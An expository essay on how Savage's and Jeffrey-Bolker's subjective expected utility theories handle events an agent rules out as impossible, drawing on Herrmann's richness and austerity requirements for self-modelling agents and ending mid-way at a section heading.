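# Ruling Out Events as Impossible in Subjective Expected Utility, for Agents Who Model Themselves

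## What it means to rule out an event

Subjective expected utility theory is a family of formal accounts of how a rational agent chooses when she does not know how things will turn out. An agent is anyone or anything that can deliberate and act. The theory represents her degrees of belief as probabilities and the strengths of her desires as numbers called utilities. On the standard view, she should prefer the option with the highest average utility, weighted by her probabilities. The theory is called subjective because both the probabilities and the utilities are her own, whether or not her beliefs are sensible or her desires decent. Frank Ramsey sketched such a theory in 1926. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972), Leonard Savage gave it the form that economists still use. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker built an alternative in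 the 1960s.

Any agent is certain that some things will not happen. The theories differ over whether she must still have preferences about them, and the question is harder when those things include her own choices.

### A decision table

Daniel Herrmann's doctoral dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023), takes its running example from Keats. The titan Hyperion, lord of the sun, has to decide whether to fight Apollo, the young god who is about to replace him. Hyperion has a fairly clear suspicion about which of them is stronger, but he does not know.

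| | Apollo is stronger (probability 0.97) | Hyperion is stronger (probability 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | Imprisoned in Tartarus: −100,000 | Rules the sun: 100,000 |
| Flee | Dethroned but free: 500 | Dethroned but free: 500 |

To get the expected utility of an act, multiply each utility in its row by the probability of the column and add:

Fight: 0.97 × (−100,000) + 0.03 × 100,000 = −94,000

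Flee: 0.97 × 500 + 0.03 × 500 = 500

So Hyperion should flee. With these utilities, fighting is better only if he assigns a probability above 0.5025 to being the stronger.

The columns are *states*, ways the world might be that the agent cannot control. An *event* is a set of states. If the table had separate columns for "Apollo is slightly stronger" and "Apollo is much stronger", then "Apollo is stronger" would be the event containing both. The cells contain *consequences*, the results the agent cares about (this is Savage's term; many authors write "outcomes"). A row is an *act*, which in Savage's theory is just a function from states to consequences, so specifying what happens in every state fully specifies the act.

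Herrmann mostly works with possible worlds instead of states. For an agent who is only thinking about one roll of a die, there are six worlds, and "the die comes up even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. The difference matters because a state leaves out what the agent does, which the row of the decision table supplies, while a world leaves out nothing. "Hyperion fights" is therefore a set of worlds, just as "Apollo is stronger" is.

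### Where the numbers come from

The table assumes Hyperion's probabilities and utilities. A *representation theorem* derives such numbers from preferences. If an agent's preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions, then there are probabilities and utilities such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson give a simple example of how we can infer beliefs from preferences. Suppose someone can choose between a prize if a coin lands heads and the same prize if it lands tails. If she strictly prefers the bet on heads, and cares about the coin only because of the prize, then she must think heads more likely. We can infer utilities in a similar way. Suppose she likes Cardiff best for a holiday and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery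 with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then her utility for Bangkok is three quarters of the way from her utility for Amsterdam to her utility for Cardiff.

Savage proved that this works in general. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function P over events, and a utility function u that is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, such that she ranks every act f by

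U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. She need not do any of this arithmetic herself. As Steele and Stefánsson concede in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, an agent could satisfy the axioms with preferences quite disconnected from what she actually believes, and some other formula might match her psychology better. They nonetheless think that the best explanation of such orderly preferences is usually that the derived numbers are her real beliefs and desires.

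This measuring procedure brings the impossible into the theory. To compare the probabilities of two events, the theorist needs to know which of two bets on them the agent prefers, whether or not she thinks such bets could exist. Savage has her rank every assignment of consequences to states, including absurd ones. Jeffrey and Bolker instead prove their theorem for a domain that leaves out whatever she takes to be impossible.

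### A state, a connection, a choice

"She is certain that it cannot happen" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

An agent can rule out a *state*. If Hyperion becomes certain that Apollo is stronger, the right-hand column gets probability zero and the rest of the table stays the same. The 100,000 in the corner then has no weight, so Hyperion could value the sun a thousand times more and still make the same choice.

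She can also rule out a *connection* between a state and a consequence. Herrmann describes an agent whose states concern tomorrow's weather and whose consequences include nuclear war. She may think rain is likely and war is possible, even on the same day, but she does not believe there is an act under which rain brings war and dry weather brings peace. She has no problem with the sentence "either it stays dry or there is a war", since any dry day makes it true, but she rejects the dependence of war on weather. Similarly, one could write a row in Hyperion's table in which he rules the sun if Apollo is stronger and goes to Tartarus if Apollo is weaker. He thinks every part of that row is possible, but he knows of nothing he could do that would have that pattern of results.

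An agent can also rule out a *choice* of her own. Suppose Hyperion knows he is a coward and is certain that he will not fight. He does not know who is stronger, but he knows what a fight would lead to in either case. Yet "Hyperion fights" is true in no world he considers possible.

A table like Savage's assigns probabilities only to its columns, which are states, so only the exclusion of a state appears in it as a zero. The table has no place to record that rain does not cause wars, or that Hyperion is going to run. Jeffrey treats acts as propositions, so if Hyperion is certain that he will run, "Hyperion fights" gets probability zero. The expected utility of fighting is an average over the worlds in which he fights, so calculating it then requires dividing by zero. One kind of exclusion can also lead to others. If Hyperion is certain that he will run, he is also certain that he will not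 end up in Tartarus, even though he has not ruled out that Apollo is strong or that losing a fight leads to prison.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann's dissertation is about an agent who thinks of herself as part of nature but still has to decide what to do. He sets two requirements for a model of her thinking.

The first requirement, *richness*, is that the model must contain all of the agent's reasoning, including her reasoning about herself. She must be able to have beliefs and desires about propositions concerning herself, just as she can about any others. If she can give a probability to rain, she can give one to her taking an umbrella. The second requirement, *austerity*, is that the model must contain only what she regards as a genuine possibility. Together, these requirements confine the model to what Herrmann calls a "cognitive Goldilocks zone".

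Both requirements are relative to the agent's own beliefs. If she thinks there may be angels, her model must include them, and the same goes for gods and magic if she takes those seriously. If she is certain that there are no angels, her model must exclude them. Likewise, the model of someone who is wrongly certain that there are no atoms must exclude atoms. Austerity therefore constrains the agent's model, not her beliefs, and she can satisfy it however many of her certainties are false.

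This relativity extends to mathematics. Herrmann builds his models out of worlds that are possible as far as the agent can tell. If she does not know whether some enormous number is prime, her model includes worlds where it is prime and worlds where it is not, even though one of these kinds is contradictory. Philosophers often complain that probabilistic models of belief only fit agents who know all logical and mathematical truths. Herrmann thinks this complaint begs the question because it depends on choosing the worlds by a standard other than the agent's.

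In February 2025 Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein restated the two requirements in a post, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. Richness now covers all the propositions that the agent "can meaningfully consider", whereas in the dissertation it covered all of her reasoning. The new requirement is weaker, because a model could contain every proposition the agent can entertain and still omit the process by which she works out what her options are. In the dissertation Herrmann counts that process as part of her reasoning, and he faults even Jeffrey's theory, which he prefers to Savage's, for taking the options as given.

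The post also adds a formal interpretation of austerity, in which events of probability zero can be treated as excluded from the model. This equates probability zero with impossibility, which a reader objected to in the comments. If a physical constant could be any real number in some range, each exact value has probability zero, yet one of them is the true value. This is a problem for the formal interpretation, but not obviously for austerity as stated in the dissertation, which refers only to what the agent takes to be possible.

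Another reader questioned the phrase "meaningfully consider". He imagined an agent who wakes repeatedly with her memory erased and has to guess which of two envelopes holds money, when the answer depends on her own forgotten choices. In his view, no probability for "today the money is in envelope 1" would lead her to bet sensibly, so the sentence does not express a proper event. The authors replied that a proposition counts if it is actually part of the agent's theory of the world, and that they make no claim about which propositions she ought to have opinions on or whether those opinions are any good. They also granted that a word like "today" needs a precise meaning before it can go into the model. The reply seems right as a reading of richness, but it means that a rich model of a confused agent will include her confusion.

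### An agent inside her environment

The authors present richness and austerity as a way to make precise part of what artificial intelligence researchers call *embedded agency*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the term with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world, is made of the same sort of parts, and can reason about and alter herself. Which action she takes is also a fact about her environment.

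AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is the formal counterpart of Alexei. AIXI spreads its probabilities over all computable environments, but it is not itself computable, so none of those environments contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist, an agent that assumes nothing in the environment can alter its policy. The mathematics excluded the alternatives to this view before AIXI could weigh them. Such an omission is a failure of richness, and austerity does not excuse it, because austerity covers only what the agent herself has ruled out.

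Herrmann says explicitly that embedded agency goes further than his two requirements. Emmy has limited memory and limited time to think, while his agents are ideal reasoners with coherent opinions about everything they can conceive of. He chose them so that he could study the tension between being part of nature and being a decision-maker without the added complication of cognitive limits. Like Emmy, his agents model themselves, and this blurs the line between ruling out a choice and ruling out a state. For Alexei, pressing a button is an input, separate from the game. For Emmy, "Emmy goes left" is a set of worlds, like rain, and she can forecast it. But unlike rain, it is also something her deliberation is supposed to settle.

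### Frameworks and rules

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein distinguish two things that people call "decision theory". A *framework* specifies what a model represents, namely which objects the agent has preferences about and which of them get probabilities and utilities. A *decision rule* specifies what to do, given such a model. Several rules can use the same framework. In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, for example, evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news if the agent learned she was going to perform it. Causal decision theory evaluates each act using probabilities adjusted for what an intervention to perform it would bring about, so the two rules can recommend different acts.

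Richness and austerity are requirements on frameworks, so in principle one can accept them and stay neutral about decision rules, but in practice austerity conflicts with some rules. Some rules compare options by considering what would happen if the agent did something that she is certain she will not do, and an austere framework contains nothing for such a rule to evaluate. In the comments on their post, the authors accept that a strong version of austerity rules out some counterfactual reasoning, which Herrmann's dissertation also intends, and that it would count against some versions of causal decision theory.

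Richness requires the agent to have beliefs about her own choices, and austerity excludes any choice she is certain she will not make. Her certainty may depend on a forecast of how she will deliberate, and deliberation requires options to compare. Can an agent who satisfies both requirements consistently exclude what she regards as impossible?

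## Savage: rank every act and give impossible events no weight

Savage excludes nothing in advance. Anything his agent is certain will not happen is excluded only later, when it gets probability zero. This works well for impossible states but much less well for impossible connections between states and consequences.

### The seven postulates

Savage numbered his conditions on preference P1 to P7. They rely on *constant acts*, which give the same consequence in every state. If Hyperion prefers an act that makes him ruler of the sun whatever happens to an act that sends him to Tartarus whatever happens, then in Savage's terms he prefers ruling the sun to Tartarus. In plain words, the postulates are:

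- P1 (ordering): the agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive. If she likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, then she likes f at least as much as h.
- P2 (the sure-thing principle): if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, her preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are.
- P3 (monotonicity): she prefers one consequence to another exactly when she would rather have it on a given event, with everything else unchanged. Null events, defined below, are exempt.
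- P4 (beliefs are independent of tastes): if she would rather stake one prize on event A than on event B, she would rather stake any other prize on A too.
- P5 (nontriviality): she is not indifferent between all consequences.
- P6 (event continuity): suppose she prefers f to g, and take any consequence x, however good or bad. She can divide the states into finitely many events, so small that putting x into f or into g on any one of them does not reverse her preference.
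- P7: if she likes f at least as much as each consequence that g could give, she likes f at least as much as g. The same holds in the other direction, and for comparisons within a single event.

P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many consequences. For all other acts, *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) states the theorem this way. If P6 holds and the union of any infinite sequence of events is also an event, then P1 to P5 hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility with a *convex-ranged* probability. Convex-ranged means that an event of probability 0.4, say, contains events of every probability from 0 to 0.4.

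The proof builds probabilities before utilities. Savage first orders events by which the agent would rather bet on, and P4 ensures that changing the prize does not change the order. If a third event overlaps neither of the two being compared, P2 lets him add it to both without changing the result. He then needs P6 to turn this order into numerical probabilities.

### A ruler made of small events

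Ranking a few events by likelihood doesn't determine their exact probabilities. If Hyperion would rather bet that Apollo is stronger than that he himself is, his probability for Apollo's being stronger could be 0.97 or 0.51. He can narrow it down by comparing the event with coin tosses. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences. Suppose he thinks Apollo's being stronger is more likely than getting one of 993 listed sequences, but less likely than getting one of 994. Then his probability lies between 0.9697 and 0.9707, and more tosses would narrow the range further.

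If the states can't be divided into arbitrarily many equally likely events, there may be no probability function that matches the agent's ordering of events by likelihood. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* cites a 1959 counterexample with five states, in which the ordering satisfies all the usual conditions on "more likely than" but no probability function agrees with it.

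P6 guarantees that there are events with arbitrarily small positive probabilities. Take any event E with positive probability. Hyperion prefers winning a prize if E occurs to winning nothing. By P6, he can divide the states into finitely many events, each so small that he would still rather have the prize on E than on that event. Each is therefore less probable than E. At least two of them must overlap E with positive probability, since otherwise a single event less probable than E would contain all of E's probability. The less probable of two such overlaps has at most half the probability of E. By repeating the process on that overlap, he gets events with positive probabilities below any given positive number.

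No finite set of states allows this, so an agent who is certain that the world can be in only finitely many states violates P6, though nothing is obviously wrong with her beliefs. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with two weaker conditions. One rules out an infinite sequence of separate, equally likely events that are not null. The other requires that if improving an act on some event takes it from worse than another act g to better than g, then improving it on some part of that event makes it exactly as good as g. Their theorem covers some finite cases, such as a bet on one of n equally likely states, so expected utility does not itself require that events can be divided into ever smaller ones.

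P6 also restricts the agent's values. It implies that no consequence is so terrible that she would refuse every chance of it, however small. Together with P7, it implies that her utilities are bounded.

### Impossible states cost little

An event is *null* if what an act yields there makes no difference to the agent's preferences. The test for this compares two acts. The first gives a good consequence on the event and a bad one everywhere else, while the second gives the bad one everywhere. If the agent is indifferent between the two acts, whatever the good and bad consequences are, the event is null. Under Savage's theorem, the null events are exactly those with probability zero.

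If Hyperion becomes certain that Apollo is stronger, the column in which Hyperion is stronger becomes null. He still has to rank acts that differ only in that column, but he is indifferent between them. P3 exempts null events, so this indifference does not conflict with his preferring the sun to Tartarus. Savage keeps the column that Austerity would delete, but deleting it would not change any of Hyperion's other preferences.

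### Impossible acts cost more

The rows of the table are a bigger problem, because Savage requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences. The philosopher John Broome calls this the *rectangular field assumption*. Suppose Hyperion has a third option, surrender, which puts him in Tartarus whoever is stronger. With two states and three consequences, there are nine functions. The table below gives the expected utility of each under his original probabilities and names the ones he can perform.

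| | Tartarus if Hyperion is stronger | Freedom if Hyperion is stronger | The sun if Hyperion is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartarus if Apollo is stronger | −100,000 (surrender) | −96,985 | −94,000 (fight) |
| Freedom if Apollo is stronger | −2,515 | 500 (flee) | 3,485 |
| The sun if Apollo is stronger | 94,000 | 97,015 | 100,000 |

Six of the nine acts, including the four best, are not open to him. The number of acts also grows very fast. As Herrmann points out, 10 states and 10 consequences give ten billion (10¹⁰) acts. P6 requires infinitely many states, so the full ranking contains infinitely many acts.

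Savage's best defence is that he uses the ranking to measure an agent's beliefs. It can therefore include an act that gives Hyperion the sun if Apollo is stronger, even if nobody will ever offer him that. Herrmann describes the ranking as a recipe for choice: in a real decision the agent has only some of the acts available, and the ranking determines what she would pick from any subset. Seeing only that Hyperion flees tells us very little about his beliefs. We can learn the rest from hypothetical comparisons, which people make all the time, for instance about holidays they cannot afford.

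Measuring beliefs requires only a few of these comparisons. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2023) uses "test acts", which give a better outcome if some event happens and a worse one if it does not. Under further conditions, he derives a unique probability function from the agent's preferences between test acts, even if she regards most other acts as incomparable. To find out how likely she thinks rain is, a theorist can offer her bets for small sums of money without mentioning war.

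Savage could also reply that his tables describe *small worlds*, models that ignore most of the distinctions the agent could draw. "Dethroned but free" might mean centuries in a pleasant valley or in a cave, and its utility of 500 can be an average over such possibilities. Such a vague consequence is compatible with many states, so some acts that look absurd are only vaguely described.

The value of a vague consequence may depend on the state. In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (printed in 1987), the game theorist Robert Aumann described a man whose beloved wife faces an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He may well prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Savage's method would then give her survival a probability above one half,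 although he believes it is one half.

The obvious repair is to include the wife's fate in the consequences, so that "$100 and she lives" differs from "$100 and she dies". But then the rectangular field assumption produces an act that yields "$100 and she lives" in the state where she dies. Savage accepted this in his reply later that month. He was willing to imagine the wife dying in the medical sense and yet returning to her husband in good health, and he added that he would not mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation. He knew that some people would find this way of talking grotesque, but he thought it useful because it allowed the theory to cover the danger of being hanged.

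Savage's reply is consistent, but it undermines the appeal to small worlds. If consequences are described coarsely, their value can vary with the state, and the agent's bets are then an inaccurate measure of its beliefs. If consequences are described in enough detail to prevent this, many of them are impossible in many states.

### Rain and war

Herrmann argues that Savage's theory fails both richness and austerity. The agent in his weather example is certain that rain does not cause wars, but the rectangular field assumption requires her to rank an act under which there is war if it rains and peace if it stays dry.

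Jeffrey had made the same complaint about similar gambles in Ramsey's theory. To consider that such a gamble might be in effect, the agent would have to revise her view of the causes of war and weather so radically as to "make nonsense of whatever judgment" she might offer. If a theorist wants to know whether she thinks rain is more likely than not, he might ask whether she would rather have war if it rains or war if it stays dry. If her probability for rain is 0.6, she should choose war if it stays dry. But to take the question seriously, she has to imagine something that connects war and rain, perhaps a general who controls both the missiles and the weather. Her probability for rain may no longer be 0.6 in a world with such a general, and her answer then reflects the beliefs she would have in that world instead of the actual beliefs the theorist wanted to learn.

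This violates an assumption that *States and Eventualities* identifies in Savage's theory, namely that the states are independent of the process of observing the agent's preferences.

A defender of Savage can tell the agent to keep her beliefs fixed while she answers. She can then say that a 60% chance of war is worse than a 40% chance, but her answer uses the probability that the theorist wanted to find out. Gaifman and Liu think that people normally reason this way, even about breakfast, working out what they prefer from how likely things are and how much they want them. Savage's theorem instead derives probabilities and utilities from preferences.

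Jeffrey's complaint is more serious for constructivists, who define subjective probability by preferences, than for realists, who think preferences only provide a way of measuring it. A realist can drop the question about war and ask about money instead. Neth, who draws this distinction, classes Savage as a constructivist. Savage's P4 requires the agent's answers about war to agree with her answers about money. If taking the war question seriously changes her beliefs, the answers may disagree, and by Savage's definition she then has no probability for rain, although nothing is wrong with her beliefs about the weather.

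Herrmann turns the example into a dilemma. Learning that the rain-and-war act was available would change the agent's whole picture of the world. A model that leaves out the reasoning by which she would adjust is not rich enough, but a model that includes it contains something she has ruled out. He also finds simpler ways in which the model is not rich enough. Savage's agent has no probabilities for her own acts, and she has probabilities for consequences only given that she performs some act. She also cannot value a state in itself, so Hyperion cannot simply wish that he were the stronger.

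A commenter on the 2025 post by Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein wrote that Savage's theory can be rich if one stretches its definitions. An act is whatever the agent ranks, and a state is whatever combines with an act to give a consequence. The mathematics allows a state to include facts about the agent.

This is true, but it creates a problem. Suppose the states specify whether Hyperion fights, so that he can have a probability for fighting. If fighting and fleeing also remain acts, the decision table has a column in which he fights and a row in which he flees, and he has to say what happens when he does both. He can avoid this if the acts are instead bets that somebody else offers him on what he will do. But a large enough prize for fighting gives him a reason to fight, so the offer may change the probability that the bookmaker is trying to measure.

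Decision theorists call this *moral hazard*, and most think it is incompatible with Savage's framework. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, analyses a simple case and concludes that the two can be compatible, at least if the aim is only to describe how the agent bets. The reader's proposal may therefore work for that purpose. But it does not help with austerity, because with three consequences, each state added to describe Hyperion triples the number of acts he has to rank.

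### A shorter ranking

Gaifman and Liu ask how much of Savage's ranking the theorem needs. They object particularly to constant acts, and they take their main example from Savage's book. A man they call John is finishing an omelette. He has five good eggs in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to check. Savage requires a constant act for every consequence, including a good six-egg omelette, so John has to rank an act that produces one even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu allow that he can imagine such a miracle, but they object that he must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside the real possibilities.

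They prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent is not indifferent between them. The theorem then gives a utility to every *feasible* consequence, meaning one that some act produces on an event that is not null. The agent still ranks all acts with finitely many consequences by their expected utility. They also prove that the theorem does not require the union of an infinite sequence of events to be an event. Savage thought this requirement was odd, but he saw no other way to complete the proof.

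Hyperion has the two constant acts he needs, fleeing and surrendering. Gaifman and Liu also keep Savage's unstated assumption that, given two acts and an event, there is always a third act that matches one of them on the event and the other elsewhere. They call this cutting and pasting. It lets Hyperion construct six of his nine acts, those in the top two rows of the table, from fighting, fleeing and surrendering. He doesn't need the three acts in the bottom row, so he doesn't have to say how much he would like to rule the sun despite being weaker than Apollo.

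Hyperion still cannot choose three of the remaining acts. The best of the three, worth 3,485, is to flee if Apollo is stronger and fight if he is not. Hyperion cannot do this because he does not know whether Apollo is stronger. So Gaifman and Liu remove the miracles, but their agent must still rank acts that would require knowledge she lacks.

Whether cutting and pasting produces the rain-and-war act depends on who the agent is. It won't if nothing she can do would start a war. It will if she is a head of state who could declare war tomorrow, but then the act is not absurd, because she could wait to see whether it rains. This is a gain in austerity but not in richness, since the agent still has no probabilities for her own acts.

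### Better in every state, but no better in expectation

The full ranking has another drawback, even if the agent can make sense of every act. Savage's probabilities are *finitely additive*, meaning that for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Most modern probability theory also assumes *countable additivity*, which extends this rule to infinite sequences of events. Savage did not want to require this, agreeing with Bruno de Finetti that a rational agent need not understand such a sophisticated idea. Abdellaoui and Wakker point out that Savage's theorem even rules out countable additivity if every set of states counts as an event.

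Suppose the states are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage's probability P is convex-ranged, so any event with positive probability must contain an event with half that probability. A single state contains no smaller event except the empty set, which has probability zero. Therefore P({n}) = 0 for every n, although the probability of all the states together is 1.

Now compare an act f, which pays 1/n in state n, with an act g, which pays 0 in every state, and let utility equal the payment. In every state f pays more. But choose any number N. The states up to N have a combined probability of 0, and in all the later states f pays less than 1/N. So

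0 ≤ U(f) ≤ 1/N for every N.

The only number that satisfies this for every N is 0, which is also the expected utility of g, so the agent is indifferent between f and g even though f is certain to pay her more. Countable additivity would prevent this indifference, because the probabilities of the single states would have to add up to 1. At least one of them would then be positive, and f would have a positive expected utility.

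For any number you name, this agent is certain that the true state is larger. She gives each state probability zero, yet she is certain that one of them is true. So "null" cannot mean "impossible" in this model. If austerity required the theorist to delete every state with probability zero, no states would be left.

Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, gave an example in which an agent satisfies all of Savage's postulates but is willing to swap an act for another that is certain to turn out worse. He concluded that a bookmaker could exploit her, but this requires her to accept trades about which she is indifferent. Wakker also showed that weak dominance always holds, so she never strictly prefers an act that is worse in every state. In the example above, she would not pay a fixed penny to exchange g for itself, but she would not mind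 paying 1/n in state n.

Wakker found that strict dominance does hold for acts with finitely many consequences. There is then a smallest possible improvement, and getting at least that much on an event with positive probability must raise expected utility. In the example, the improvements shrink towards zero.

In a recent LessWrong post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, Shuo Li argues that Savage's postulates are always incompatible with strict dominance when there are countably many states. The post is based on joint proofs with Jingni Yang. For larger sets of states, the result needs the axiom of constructibility, an extra assumption about which sets exist. Li is arguing against the popular claim that an agent should maximise expected utility because this protects her from choosing dominated options.

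Li concludes that every preference ordering satisfying Savage's axioms contains a pair of acts like f and g. This cannot be right without some assumption about consequences, because an agent who distinguishes only two consequences can satisfy all of the axioms, and by Wakker's result she then respects strict dominance. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) presents Li's conclusion as conditional. Countable additivity would block it, as would a separate dominance axiom or a suitable restriction on the acts, consequences or states.

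In the comments, a reader objected that Li's construction depends on finite additivity, which the reader thought had fallen out of favour. Li agreed that the result does not apply if probabilities are countably additive and only some sets of states count as events, but considers this a serious concession because it gives up Savage's ambition to evaluate every act. Li thinks this ambition matters especially for artificial general intelligence, which should by definition be able to evaluate all acts.

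Anyone who accepts austerity already rejects the demand to rank every act, so they concede nothing here. Gaifman and Liu assign expected utilities only to acts with finitely many consequences, because they think a decision theory needs to handle only choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences. By Wakker's result, this restriction is enough to restore strict dominance, even without countable additivity.

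## Jeffrey and Bolker: leave the impossible out

Savage's agent ranks everything, and her preferences then reveal which events have no weight. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965, second edition 1983), Jeffrey instead has his agent compare only propositions that could be true as far as she knows. Bolker proved the theorems behind Jeffrey's model in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967), he interpreted them for philosophers and compared the model with the classical ones.

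### One algebra for everything

A proposition is a set of worlds that the agent considers possible. A *Boolean algebra* is a collection of propositions that contains the negation of each of its members, and the conjunction and disjunction of any two. If "it rains" and "there is a war" are in the algebra, so are "it does not rain" and "it rains or there is a war". The algebra therefore contains a proposition true in every world, T, and one true in none, F.

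Every sentence the agent has ruled out expresses the same proposition, F. A proposition is a set of worlds, and "Hyperion flees and does not flee" is true in none of Hyperion's worlds, so it expresses F. If he is certain that there are no angels, "there are angels" is also true in none of them, so it expresses F too. The theorist therefore only has to remove F from the ranking to remove everything Hyperion considers impossible.

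The same algebra contains propositions about the agent, such as "Hyperion fights" and "tomorrow Hyperion will be almost sure that Apollo is stronger". Hyperion can combine these with propositions about the weather or about Apollo, and he has preferences and probabilities for all of them. The theory therefore meets most of the richness requirement, although some philosophers deny that an agent can have probabilities for her own acts.

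Bolker's theorem needs two more conditions on the algebra. First, it must be *atomless*, which means that every proposition except F can be split into two stronger propositions, neither of which is F. The algebra for one roll of a die, with six worlds and 64 propositions, fails this condition because "the die shows three" cannot be split this way. Adding the weather would split it into "three and rain" and "three and no rain", but then those two could not be split.

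An atomless algebra has no consequences in Savage's sense. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown. How much you want the swim depends on how likely you think these things are, and the same is true of any more detailed description of the swim. Herrmann thinks philosophers sometimes make too much of this. The algebra contains no single worlds, but you can still recover a utility function defined on worlds.

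Second, the algebra must be *complete*. Any set of its propositions, however large, must have a disjunction and a conjunction in the algebra. Counting every set of worlds as a proposition would ensure this, but the sets that contain a single world would then be atoms, as Mongin and Baccelli (2020) point out in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*. The standard example of an algebra that satisfies both conditions treats worlds as points on a line from 0 to 1 and propositions as regions of that line, and it counts two regions as the same proposition if the difference between them has no length. A single point has no length, so this construction identifies it with F.

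### The axioms

To prefer one proposition to another is, roughly, to prefer learning that it is true. The agent's preferences over the propositions other than F must satisfy four conditions:

- Ordering: she can compare any two propositions, and her preferences are transitive.
- Averaging: take two propositions that cannot both be true. If she prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them in her ranking. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
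- Impartiality: take two incompatible propositions A and B between which she is indifferent, and a third, C, which is incompatible with both and not equally desirable. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must remain so when any other proposition incompatible with A and B replaces C.
- Continuity: suppose a sequence of propositions gets weaker and weaker, such as "Apollo comes within a day", "Apollo comes within two days" and so on. If she ranks the limit, "Apollo comes eventually", strictly between two other propositions, then from some point on she ranks every member of the sequence between them too. The same holds for a sequence that gets stronger, provided its limit is something she ranks.

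Averaging keeps anything an agent considers impossible out of her ranking. Suppose Hyperion ranks B below A but is certain that B will not happen. He is then indifferent between A and "A or B", because they are no different for him, but Averaging requires him to prefer A. Broome makes the same point numerically, noting that if B had probability zero, adding it to A would leave the average unchanged. An agent who satisfies the axioms therefore gives a positive probability to everything she ranks.

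Impartiality is a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B both have a desirability of 0, while C has a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.1. If A has a probability of 0.1, "A or C" has a desirability of 5, because C accounts for half of its probability. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" has a desirability of only 2.5. So when C is good news, the agent prefers to combine it with the less likely of the two. If she is indifferent between the two combinations, A and B must be equally likely, and the axiom ensures that this result doesn't depend on which C is used.

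This explanation uses the expected utility formula that the axiom is supposed to help prove. Jeffrey and Bolker both acknowledged the problem, and Herrmann calls it "kind of cheating". Mongin and Baccelli object that Impartiality has no apparent justification apart from its role in the proof. Broome replies that Savage's P4 is in the same position, because it makes sense as a test for equal probability only if one already thinks of a bet as an average. The comparison seems fair, since both tests rely on the idea that a greater chance of something good is better.

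### Bolker's existence theorem

Suppose an agent's preferences over a complete atomless Boolean algebra, without F, satisfy the four conditions. Bolker proved that there are then a probability measure P and a *signed measure* v such that she likes A at least as much as B exactly when U(A) ≥ U(B), where

U(A) = v(A)/P(A).

A signed measure is additive in the same way as a probability, but it can be negative. Broome recommends thinking of v as a convenient construction, the product of probability and desirability. Since v and P are both additive, for any incompatible A and B

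U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of a disjunction is therefore the average desirability of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is if the disjunction is true.

For example, suppose Hyperion thinks there is a 10% chance that he will fight, and that his choice is no evidence about who is stronger.

| | Probability P | Desirability U | v = P × U |
|---|---|---|---|
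| He fights and Apollo is stronger | 0.097 | −100,000 | −9,700 |
| He fights and he is stronger | 0.003 | 100,000 | 300 |
| He flees and Apollo is stronger | 0.873 | 500 | 436.5 |
| He flees and he is stronger | 0.027 | 500 | 13.5 |

The desirability of any combination of rows is the sum of their entries in the last column divided by the sum of their probabilities. For "Hyperion fights", this is (−9,700 + 300)/0.1 = −94,000, as in Savage's table. The same formula gives (300 + 13.5)/0.03 = 10,450 for "Hyperion is stronger" and −9,550 for "Apollo is stronger". So Hyperion, unlike Savage's agent, can wish he were stronger than Apollo, and how strongly he wishes it depends partly on how likely he thinks he is to fight.

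(The four rows alone would not satisfy Bolker's conditions. Each must be divisible into more specific propositions, and its desirability is then an average over those.)

The division into rows is arbitrary. If S₁, S₂ and so on are mutually exclusive and one of them must be true, then

U(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A and Sᵢ),

leaving out any Sᵢ that is incompatible with A. The answer is the same however the theorist divides up the possibilities. Savage's user, by contrast, has to find states that do not depend on what she does.

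Herrmann assumes that P and v are countably additive, so if one act is better than another under each possibility in an infinite sequence, it is also better on average. Savage's theory does not guarantee this.

### Bolker's objection

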